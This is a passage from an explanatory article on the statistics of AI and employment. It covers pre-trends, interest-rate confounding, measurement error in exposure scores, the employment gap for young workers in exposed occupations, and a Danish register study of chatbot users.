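| The earlier trend, give or take 0.2 points (M = 0.2) | −0.30 to 0.10 points |

This applies the method loosely, because the pandemic falls in the gap between the two windows. Rambachan and Roth also allow for sampling error in both the earlier and the later estimates. If the two estimates are independent, doing so raises the upper end of the third row from 0.52 to about one point.

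Researchers who find an effect usually raise M̄ until the range includes zero, then ask whether drift that large is believable. For a null, the useful number is the M̄ at which the range reaches the smallest effect that would matter. That M̄ is about 0.94 for a half-point margin, even ignoring sampling error, and about 2.5 for a one-point margin. The null on unemployment is therefore fairly robust against a one-point rise but not at all against a half-point one.

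Knowledge of the economy can narrow the range of plausible effects. Rambachan and Roth's method lets researchers assume the direction of the drift between groups, for example when another policy that would help the treated group started at the same time. For AI, the obvious concurrent change is the rise in interest rates in 2022.

### Unemployment claims rose before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that much of the worsening in exposed jobs came before generative AI was in wide use. They used monthly US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which give the last occupation of people claiming benefits in each state. They calculated unemployment risk for each of 22 broad occupation groups by dividing estimated monthly claimants by the sum of claimants and employed workers. They compared the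 groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score.

Risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed groups than in unexposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, when exposed workers could work from home. It narrowed sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed groups rose from its low point in early 2022 and leveled off after the release. The pattern was similar with other exposure scores, including one based on use of Claude.

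They also used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which risk shifted. It found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at all five exposure levels. This is weaker evidence than the narrowing itself, partly because the 2022 break also appears in the least exposed groups. The procedure also required at least twelve months between breaks, and these fall exactly twelve months apart, so the rule may have helped to set the 2022 date.

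The low point in early 2022 makes the choice of baseline important. These are average risks, from the same records:

| Occupation group | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Office and administrative | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

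Computer workers' risk has almost doubled since 2022, but it is only a fifth higher than before the pandemic, and office workers' risk is slightly lower than it was then. Some of the rise since 2022 is therefore a return to normal after an unusually good year. However, exposed workers' risk has risen relative to construction workers' on either baseline, because construction workers' risk fell too.

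Frank and colleagues think this makes ChatGPT's release a "faulty natural experiment". Their data support the narrower point that exposed occupations were already declining by November 2022, so a comparison starting then begins partway through the decline. The data are less suited to showing that AI had no effect, because unemployment claims omit people who never had a job or cannot claim benefits, and a technology that spreads gradually would not produce a sharp break at its release.

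### Interest rates as a rival explanation

The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them faster than at any time in four decades. To see whether the rate increases could explain the pattern, Frank and colleagues ran a series of regressions of the base-10 logarithm of unemployment risk across occupation groups, states and months.

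One version of the model allowed risk in exposed occupations to change after ChatGPT but not to respond differently to interest rates. The coefficient on exposure after ChatGPT was 0.261 and highly significant, which implies that risk in a fully exposed group rose by about 82% relative to an unexposed one (10^0.261 ≈ 1.82). When the effect of exposure could also vary with the interest rate, the coefficient fell to −0.110 and was no longer significant, and the terms specific to AI after ChatGPT explained less than 0.1% of the variation in risk.

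The result shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of AI. In a simpler version of the model, a fully exposed group's risk is 66% below an unexposed group's when the interest rate is zero and 19% below when it is 5%. That difference is enough to produce most of the narrowing without any AI.

But it does not establish that interest rates were responsible. The rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so the data include almost no period of high rates without ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the models as an accounting of variance, with no claim about causes. The −0.110 also applies to a month with an interest rate of zero, and no month since the release has come close to that. Because the model can barely separate the two explanations, its insignificant coefficient is another underpowered null. It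 shows that the evidence for an AI effect in these data is fragile, but it does not rule one out.

Other events fit the timing just as well. Software companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and starting in 2022, a US tax change required firms to spread the cost of software development over five years instead of deducting it at once. Frank and colleagues do not choose among these explanations.

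There is also evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Meng and Chen cite a February 2026 note in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that, by their measure, exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of a fall in young workers' employment to monetary policy. Both findings concern young workers, so they don't settle what happened to exposed workers as a whole.

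For a null result, the direction of this bias matters more than its cause. If higher rates hurt exposed occupations, they pushed estimates toward a loss, so a study that still found no loss is stronger evidence than it seems. The Budget Lab comparison starts in early 2022, when rates were near zero. The lower end of its 95% interval is −5.0%, just past the 4.6% loss under full conversion. If higher rates had cut jobs in exposed occupations by only half a percent by early 2026, correcting for this would move the lower end to −4.5% and exclude full conversion, as long as AI time follows the exposure scores.

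A comparison that starts in late 2022, when the federal funds rate had already passed 3%, has little of this protection. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and the cuts may have helped exposed occupations and hidden part of any job loss from AI.

### Removing a trend is a judgment

A researcher who finds a pre-trend can subtract it. The estimate is the gap in growth between the two groups since the start date, minus the gap over an earlier window of the same length. This relies on an assumption Egami and Yamauchi call "parallel trends-in-trends", under which the groups may grow at different rates as long as the difference would have stayed the same without AI.

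In the employer survey data, subtracting the earlier estimate from the later one has opposite effects on the two versions of the regression. The intervals below are calculated as if the two estimates were independent.

| Regression | Estimate, 2022–25 | Minus the 2016–19 estimate | 95% interval after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad groups | −2.7% | −1.1% | −3.5% to +1.3% |
| Within broad groups | −0.7% | −1.7% | −4.5% to +1.1% |

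Without broad-group controls, subtracting the earlier trend removes more than half of the apparent loss, and what remains is not significant. With the controls, subtracting the trend more than doubles the estimated loss, to slightly above the loss under full conversion. The second row's interval ended at −2.2% before subtraction and ends at −4.5% after it, so the bound on job loss per hour of AI use roughly doubles. Removing a trend adds the sampling error of the earlier window, so it usually makes a null result less informative, even when the result becomes more believable.

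The choice of pre-trend window can move the estimate as much as sampling error does. In the re-estimated Chandar comparison, exposed occupations lost 3.9% relative to the others between early 2015 and mid-2017. Subtracting that decline would raise the estimate for the AI years from +0.6% to +4.5%. But a straight line fitted to all of 2015 to 2019 slopes slightly upward, and removing that trend lowers the estimate to +0.2%. Both choices are defensible, and the resulting estimates differ by more than the whole loss under full conversion.

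Meng and Chen's bounds on job loss per hour of AI use change much more for Chandar's dates than for the Budget Lab's, where the 2015–2019 trend is only −0.06% a year. Starting the Budget Lab trend in 2017 comes closest to excluding full conversion, but falls just short.

An economist writing on the World Bank's Development Impact blog prefers more years of earlier data, partly because a difference in trends then has more time to emerge. But Roth warns that trends in distant years may be a poor guide to the present, as in a study of COVID-19 cases, where parallel trends before 2019 would be uninformative. Every window for AI has this problem, because 2020 and 2021 are unusable for most purposes and the labor market in 2019 was very different from that in 2022. A null that holds over several reasonable windows is more convincing than one that depends on a single window, provided the researcher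 reports all of them.

### A doubtful start date

All of these methods need a date that separates the years before AI from the years after. Most studies use November 2022, when public awareness of AI changed suddenly but its abilities did not. Frank and colleagues note that AI had been improving for years before then. The length of tasks that leading models can complete on half their attempts has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Employers may also act on what they expect AI to do before they use it, and programmers could already use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from June 2022.

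A study is less likely to detect an effect if its post-AI period starts too early. Suppose AI had no effect on the unemployment gap until mid-2024 and then widened it steadily, adding a full percentage point by January 2026. Averaged over the months since November 2022, the rise would be only about a quarter of a point, and the CPS comparison would have had roughly a 27% chance of detecting it. If the same rise had begun right after ChatGPT's release, the average would be half a point and the chance 77%. A null result for the whole period is therefore weak evidence of no effect in its last year.

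Starting too late can instead hide an AI effect. If a researcher sets the start in 2024, any job losses that AI caused in 2023 become part of the baseline. Worse, a researcher who removes the trend up to 2024 would treat an early AI effect as ordinary drift and subtract it from the later years too.

A gradual effect can also look just like a diverging trend, and a test for a sudden break has little power to detect it. Studies can avoid relying on a start date by reporting a separate estimate for each quarter, as event studies do, or by relating the change in each occupation's employment to the change in its AI hours. Quarterly estimates are noisier than an average over three years. The second approach requires figures for each occupation over time, which Meng and Chen ask employment trackers to publish.

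## What an average effect can miss: exposure errors, affected comparison groups and young workers

A comparison between exposed and less exposed occupations can mislead even if both would have grown at the same rate without AI. The exposure scores may sort occupations badly, or AI may change employment in the comparison group too. Job losses may also affect too few workers to change the average much. None of these problems increases the standard error, so a study can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

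### How errors in exposure scores shrink an estimate

Suppose an occupation's score is its true exposure plus an error. Statisticians call the error classical if it has no relation to true exposure or to anything else that affects employment. When researchers regress job growth on such scores, the estimate is on average

true effect × V/(V + N)

Here V is the variance of true exposure across occupations and N is the variance of the errors. The fraction V/(V + N) is the reliability ratio, and the shrinkage is called attenuation. It happens because some occupations get high scores only through error. High-scoring and low-scoring occupations therefore differ less in true exposure than in score, so their job growth also differs less than it would if the scores were accurate.

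For example, suppose one more unit of exposure reduces an occupation's employment by 3%. A study with perfect exposure scores and a standard error of 1 point would find a significant loss 85% of the time. If the scores' reliability ratio is instead 0.4, the estimate averages −1.2%. The errors also spread the scores over a wider range, which cuts the standard error to about 0.63 points. A typical 95% interval then runs from −2.4% to just above zero, so the result is null even though the interval excludes the true loss of 3%.

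A researcher who knew the ratio could divide the estimate and its standard error by it. The interval would then run from −6.1% to +0.1% and would again contain the true loss.

Control variables make attenuation worse, because they remove true differences in exposure and leave classical errors in place. If the controls explain a share R² of the variation in the scores, the reliability ratio falls from λ to (λ − R²)/(1 − R²). For example, if λ is 0.8 and the controls explain 60% of the variation, the ratio falls to 0.5. This may explain part of the change in the regression on employer survey data, where the estimated loss shrank from 2.7% to 0.7% once the comparison stayed within broad occupation groups. If λ and R² had the values in this invented example, attenuation alone would have cut the estimate to 1.7%, about half of the drop.

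Misclassifying jobs also shrinks the estimated effect in studies that compare groups. Suppose AI cuts employment by 5% in exposed jobs and has no effect on other jobs. If 20% of the jobs classified as exposed are not exposed, and 10% of those in the comparison group are exposed, employment falls by 4% in the first group and 0.5% in the second. The measured gap is then 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.

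### How far the scores agree

Researchers can't calculate the reliability ratio directly because they can't observe true exposure. If two scores are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals the ratio. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and Felten, Raj and Seamans's measure. Under those assumptions, a study using either score would estimate an effect 83% as large as the true one.

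That is probably too optimistic, because different scores share errors. In many recent measures an AI model rates each task, and *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) splits such a rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + shared bias + the rater's own bias + noise

Averaging over many raters reduces the last two parts but not the shared bias, and comparing the raters with each other cannot reveal that bias. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.97 between the scores that different AI models gave occupations using the same rubric. This shows that the models apply the rubric alike, but not that the rubric captures what AI does to jobs.

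Raters do not always agree that closely. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading AI models apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and their agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. In a difference-in-differences design, the estimates for individuals varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. Changing the model alone turned an estimate for counties from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, which is a null result.

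Scores of what AI could do also differ from records of what people do with it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found that only 7.6% of the tasks they matched to Anthropic's usage measure score above zero. They caution that a task may score zero only because people use another company's AI for it, or because adoption is slow. The two kinds of score are not independent, because Anthropic's measure gives zero to any task that Eloundou and colleagues scored below one half, however often people use Claude for it.

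Mouchel and colleagues also rebuilt the task scores with seven AI models whose weights are public. Most of the disagreement with the older scores concerned tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. Eloundou and colleagues count these tasks as half exposed, a weight that can't be tested against data. With that weight, fewer workers are exposed under one version of the new index than under the original, but more are exposed if only tasks that a chatbot can speed up by itself are counted.

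A fixed exposure score for each occupation also hides changes within that occupation. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) scored the AI exposure of 9.4 million US job postings from 2021 to mid-2025. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. They attribute 52% of the decline after mid-2023 to employers shifting their hiring toward less exposed jobs, and 39% to changes in the tasks of similar jobs. A study of employment by occupation cannot measure the second change, because the company keeps the job and rewrites its description.

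### When errors do more than shrink the estimate

Classical measurement error biases an estimate toward zero, so a researcher who finds an effect can assume the true one is larger. Scores from AI companies' records don't allow that assumption, because the people who use a given chatbot are not a random sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but make up only 3.4% of US employment. For food preparation workers, the figures are 0.7% and 8.8%.

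Yin and Ogut replace the reliability ratio with

estimate / true effect = λκ/(λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining error. When λ is 1, the formula reduces to the classical case. Some invented values show how it behaves otherwise:

| λ | κ | Estimate as a share of the true effect |
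|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 160% |

Scores that exaggerate the differences between occupations shrink the estimate further, while scores that understate them can make it too large. Since people in exposed occupations also use chatbots the most, λ is probably above 1 for most measures of use.

Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression ten times on Census data covering 13.1 million person-years, changing only the source of the conversation data used to measure exposure. With the earliest release of consumer data from Claude, one standard deviation more exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points, and with the latest release by 0.22 points. With data from Claude's business customers, the effect was positive at every release.

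They then reweighted the conversations so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of US employment. The estimate using Claude data shrank by 93% and was no longer statistically significant, while the one using Microsoft Copilot data shrank by 42% and stayed significant. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range for the true effect. This assumes that the mix of tasks people bring to a chatbot within each occupation distorts the scores in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. Neither estimate accounts for people who have lost their jobs to AI, since they no longer use a chatbot for that work.

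### Whether a null survives a change of measure

Eckhardt and Goldschlag put more weight on their null result because it held across five exposure measures. This guards against a quirk in one measure, but an error shared by all five would shrink all five estimates. The five may also identify different workers as exposed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that leading measures flag substantially different occupations. The measures' correlation with wages ranges from 0.27 for Webb's patent-based measure to 0.54 for one by Felten and colleagues, so a shock to well-paid work would bias some estimates more than others.

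Changing the measure can also turn a significant result into a null without changing the estimate much. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used the CPS to compare employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the rest. They calculated this difference for workers aged 22 to 25, then subtracted the same figure for ages 30 to 49. Economists call the result a triple difference. The estimates below compare July 2025 to September 2026 with most of 2022, in log points. A log point is close to one percent when changes are small.

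| Exposure measure | Triple difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | −12.7 | 5.6 |
| Observed Claude use | −7.6 | 5.5 |
| What AI could do (a capability score) | −7.3 | 5.3 |

Only the top row is statistically significant, but the three estimates lie within about one standard error of each other, so they don't show that young workers fell behind on one measure and kept pace on the others. All three are compatible with a loss of 10%, and the two below the top row are also compatible with no loss.

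### When AI changes the comparison group

A difference-in-differences estimate measures the effect on the exposed group minus the effect on the comparison group. The estimate equals the effect on the exposed group only if AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose each group has 100,000 jobs and AI directly removes 5,000 from the exposed group.

| What happens in the comparison group | Change in exposed jobs | Change in comparison jobs | Estimate | Total jobs lost |
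|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5% | 0 | −5 points | 5,000 |
| Employers create 3,000 jobs for displaced workers | −5% | +3% | −8 points | 2,000 |
| Displaced workers spend less, which costs 3,000 jobs | −5% | −3% | −2 points | 8,000 |
| AI removes 5,000 jobs there too | −5% | −5% | 0 | 10,000 |

The estimate ranks the last three rows backwards, with the largest gap where the economy loses fewest jobs.

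Unemployment comparisons can also go wrong because displaced workers may compete for existing jobs. If 3,000 of the 5,000 become shop assistants in place of other applicants, they count as employed. The 3,000 applicants who lose out become unemployed instead, and the CPS records a less exposed last job for most of them. Unemployment rises by 2,000 people in the exposed group and 3,000 in the comparison group, so AI appears to have reduced the relative unemployment of exposed workers.

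Such spillovers can make a null more or less convincing, depending on their direction. If displaced workers moved into newly created comparison jobs, the measured gap overstates the loss, so a null is stronger evidence than it looks. If competition or lower spending reduced employment in the comparison group, the gap understates the loss and a null is weaker evidence. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that exposed workers were not changing occupation more than before, which suggests that spillovers through job changes have been small. Their finding does not cover people who chose a less exposed occupation for their first job.

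The last row of the table is the hardest problem, because the estimate leaves out any loss common to every group, however large. This is a realistic worry for AI, which people use in most occupations. If AI time is spread as evenly as the survey of work hours suggests, and employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, even occupations with a zero exposure score would lose about 1.7% of their jobs. The comparison would show only the further loss in exposed occupations, about 1%. It would show 4.6% if AI time followed the exposure scores and occupations with a zero score lost nothing.

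More elaborate designs can subtract even more. A triple difference also removes anything that hits young and older workers in exposed jobs alike. In one of Meng and Chen's comparisons, using employer records by industry, workers aged 35 to 44 in exposed industries fell behind those in other industries by 4.7 log points, with a standard error of 2.2. That is about the relative loss that full conversion would cause if AI time followed the exposure scores, yet the triple difference treats it as background. (In the CPS, older workers in exposed occupations grew faster than others, so the 4.7 may have little to do with AI.)

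Likewise, some versions of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each firm's overall growth in each month, so a company that responded to AI by freezing hiring equally across all jobs would contribute nothing to those estimates.

Researchers can look in total employment for losses shared by all groups of workers, but then they have no comparison group. US payrolls grew by 3.1% from November 2022 to June 2026. If AI had already reduced employment by 2%, payrolls would have grown by about 5% without it, and nobody knows whether normal growth was 3.1% or 5%.

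### A large loss in a small group

The payroll study shows how an average can hide a large relative loss for one group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. From the release of ChatGPT to June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The researchers see no evidence of widespread displacement.

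But workers aged 22 to 25 had a different experience. Here are their jobs by exposure, scaled so that the age group starts with 100:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | Change | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed two-fifths of occupations | 57 | −11% | 50.7 |
| Other three-fifths | 43 | +10% | 47.3 |
| All | 100 | −2% | 98.0 |

If employment of young workers in exposed occupations had grown as fast as in other occupations, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The 21-point difference in growth is the same gap measured relative to the 2022 level.

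Workers in this age group make up less than 10% of the sample, so young workers in exposed occupations were at most 5.7% of it. An 11% fall in their number removes about 0.6% of all jobs. Even the full 21% shortfall comes to only 1.2% of all jobs over three and a half years, while the sample grew by 6%.

Comparing occupations across all ages dilutes the effect almost as much. If a tenth of exposed workers are aged 22 to 25, the gap among them lowers employment in the exposed group by about 2%. The re-estimated Budget Lab comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it would have about a 10% chance of a significant result if the true effect were that size. Its null result is therefore almost no evidence against a gap this large among young workers.

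For workers aged 35 to 40, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 0.1% more than in the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The 95% interval, −6.0% to +6.2%, rules out a loss as large as the one among young workers but not a loss of 5%, which is roughly what full conversion would cause if AI time followed the exposure scores.

An average across all ages and uses can also hide effects of opposite signs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those where they mostly collaborate with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more collaboration was associated with 2.4% higher growth.

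### A gap is not the same as a net loss

The 19% figure also depends on the comparison group, which grew by 10%. Part of that growth probably came from young people who took less exposed jobs but would otherwise have taken exposed ones.

At one extreme, every missing exposed worker found a less exposed job. Without that shift, both groups would have shrunk by 2%, like the age group as a whole. Exposed employment would then be only about 9% lower than otherwise, and AI would not have reduced total employment among young people. At the other extreme, nobody moved, and exposed jobs would have grown by 10% without AI. Young people would then have about 11% fewer jobs than without AI (12 of every 110).

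Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations, which favors the second case. But a graduate whose first job is in a less exposed occupation doesn't count as switching. Figures in Meng and Chen's study favor the first case. The share of all 22-to-25-year-olds with a job was 72.3% in most of 2022 and 72.0% from mid-2025 to September 2026. Such a small change would be surprising if one young worker in nine had lost out on a job. But this share counts part-time and badly paid jobs fully, so it doesn't show whether young people found equally good work.

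### Why unemployment misses people whom nobody hired

In the payroll data, the gap comes from hiring. After 2022, hiring rates for young workers in exposed occupations diverged from those in the least exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

This is a blind spot for studies of unemployment by occupation. Consider a graduate who in 2019 would have become a junior analyst and in 2026 gets no offer. She could appear in the CPS in several ways:

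- If she has never worked, she is unemployed without an occupation, and the comparison omits her.
- If she worked in a café as a student, she is an unemployed café worker, which raises unemployment in the comparison group.
- If she goes back to university and stops looking for work, she is outside the labor force.
- If she takes a job in a shop, she is employed.

Unemployment does not rise among exposed workers in any of these cases, and in one the measured gap moves the wrong way. Meng and Chen's results fit this pattern. Their triple-difference estimates for mid-2025 to September 2026 were −12.7 log points for employment and +0.1 percentage points (standard error 0.7) for unemployment. The unemployment estimate is also imprecise and would usually have missed a one-point rise. Comparing graduates with non-graduates, as Fairlie and Wu did, avoids having to classify people by their last job.

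### How much of the young workers' gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, describe their results as patterns and do not claim to have estimated the effect of AI, but the evidence that AI contributed is still substantial. Measured the same way, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap is linked to occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, as one would expect from automation. Under five other exposure measures, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was still down by 10% to 13%. The decline was sharpest, at about 19%, in the states that use Claude most.

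Several other results weaken the case, starting with education. For ages 22 to 25, these are the differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms present in the data since 2018:

| Controls | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9% | −25.0% to −10.8% |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1% | −19.5% to +1.3% |
| College share, interest-rate exposure and remote work | −8.0% | −19.2% to +3.2% |

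Controlling for education halves the estimate and makes it insignificant at the usual 5% level. This null result is weak evidence of no effect because the confidence interval still includes the original 18%. It is also unclear whether the analysis should control for education. If graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, the control removes part of the effect. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because among occupations with few graduates, the more exposed ones still lost young workers while the least exposed ones grew.

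The gap also partly predates wide use of AI. In a November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in earlier years. The longer data in the August 2026 revision show that it did. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points from 2018–19 to its peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

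Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, soon after interest rates began to rise. They argue that employment falls with a delay after a hiring freeze, because workers leave gradually and aren't replaced. That could explain the fall in 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for why the gap kept widening in 2026. SIEPR takes a middle position, reporting that with added controls the declines become notable only from 2024, when companies were using much better AI.

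National surveys show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, the relative loss for the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth was 2.2% between 2022 and 2024, with an interval from a 5.5% loss to a 1.1% gain. The ADP figure for the same period is 13.2%. If the survey's weights are right, this null result rules out a national loss close to the ADP figure. The Census Bureau revised those weights for 2024, and counting respondents without weights raises the estimated loss to 4.7%.

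The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where ADP shows a relative loss of 23% and the survey shows 21%. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, which suggests the national figure is smaller because ADP's clients are not typical in those sectors. ADP also lacks job titles for about 30% of workers. When the researchers filled in missing occupations from each worker's other records, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was down 12% by June 2026, compared with 8% without filling them in.

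### Government records and earlier recessions

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from records of employers and their workers, cover most US jobs. They don't record occupations, so researchers score each industry's exposure to AI by the occupations of its workers. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12.4% in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed industries. Most of the decline came from fewer hires, as in the ADP data.

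This makes it unlikely that the decline is specific to ADP's clients. The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause, because Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had done anything with it. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, though measured against a smaller workforce. Tucker also finds signs that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. Danish registers link workers to their employers, which has let researchers test directly whether firms that adopted AI drive such a decline.

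Meng and Chen used the same Census data to ask whether young workers in these industries had fallen behind before. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, both in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest, using 21 states with data back to the 1990s. They measured changes in log points from the year before each downturn, or the year before ChatGPT's release, to about three years later.

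| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | To late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The triple differences have standard errors of 3.7 to 4.7 points, so the three figures are practically indistinguishable. Generative AI cannot have caused the first two. Industries that now score high on exposure seem to cut back on young workers whenever they reduce hiring.

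The comparison does not rule out an effect of AI. The United States was not in a recession in 2025, and older workers in exposed industries had kept their jobs. Meng and Chen also calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession. Nearly all were between −8.4 and +8.3 points, so −17.8 is far outside the normal range. Something unusual happened to young workers in these industries, and possible causes include AI and a slump in white-collar hiring.

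Meng and Chen then reassigned the exposure labels at random to see how often chance would produce a triple difference this large. It did so about 0.2% of the time when any industry could get any label, and 12% of the time when labels could move only within broad sectors, such as finance. The decline may therefore have affected whole sectors rather than just their most exposed industries, although restricting the labels also leaves less variation with which to detect an effect.

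### Searching many subgroups

Checking every subgroup for effects that an average might hide can produce false positives. At the 5% level, a researcher who tests 20 independent subgroups has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if AI has had no effect on any of them (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). Testing by age, sex, education, region and exposure measure produces far more than 20 combinations. Meng and Chen state that they did not adjust their intervals for multiple testing.

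The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The payroll study's regression without controls gives 24 estimates, for six age groups and four exposure levels, so each needs a p-value below 0.2%, or an estimate at least 3.1 standard errors from zero. The estimate for the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth is 5 standard errors from zero, so it remains significant. Two others that look significant on their own are about 2 standard errors from zero and do not remain significant. With the education control, the youngest workers' estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, which would not be significant even as a single test.

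Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the young workers' gap, especially since Tucker found a similar result in other data. Confounding remains possible, because correcting for multiple tests does not account for a hiring slump that affects the same workers.

Splitting the data also reduces statistical power, so subgroup tests can miss real effects as well as find spurious ones. Meng and Chen's CPS triple difference for young workers was −1.8 log points from ChatGPT's release to June 2025, a null result. The minimum detectable effect was 11.3 log points, so the test could have missed a 10% loss and the null was weak evidence that young workers were safe. From July 2025 the estimate was −12.7 log points.

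Naming the subgroup first and then testing it on new data protects against flukes better than any correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations in August 2025, and the gap has since widened by four points, whereas a fluke would more likely have shrunk. Only those four points are new evidence, because people whom employers did not hire in 2024 are still missing from the payroll in 2026.

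## The Danish register study: what a precise null rules out

Most US studies infer who uses AI from people's occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and followed the same people's pay and hours in government records. They found no effect on the earnings or hours of chatbot users, or on total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2%, which is a tight bound for this field. Whether it is tight enough to be strong evidence of no effect depends on how much more the chatbot users and the encouraging workplaces used AI than the groups they were compared with.

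### Measuring use directly

In late 2024 Statistics Denmark sent a survey to the digital mailboxes of 115,000 workers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots can speed up at least one task: software development, IT support, customer support, marketing, journalism, teaching, law, accounting, financial advice, human resources and office work. These jobs make up about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. The researchers linked every respondent to monthly tax records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

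Only 22% of the people invited were in the final analysis, and keen chatbot users may have been more willing to answer. To check this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted more respondents but barely changed reported chatbot use.

The study makes two main comparisons, both relative to November 2022. The first is between the earnings of chatbot users and those of non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots. The second is between workplaces that encourage chatbot use, which employ about 43% of respondents, and workplaces that don't.

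Both comparisons stay within an occupation. A slump in software hiring affects developers whether or not they use chatbots, so it creates a gap between users and non-users only if it hits one group's employers harder. Exposure studies compare different occupations, so the same slump can look like an effect of AI. They also use exposure scores in place of data on actual AI use.

The drawback is that workers and firms choose whether to adopt chatbots. Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than comparable non-users, and all of that difference existed before ChatGPT. Firms that encourage chatbots are slightly younger and more productive. Still, firm age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms often made different choices. But those characteristics don't capture a firm's plans. If firms that expected to expand were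 also more likely to encourage chatbots, their growth could hide job losses from AI.

### What the records show

Humlum and Vestergaard plot most of their 95% intervals in charts and state the bounds in the text.

| Outcome | Comparison | Effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Chatbot users and non-users | Above 2% on average, above 3% month by month |
| Total hours in the occupation | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and others | Above 2% |
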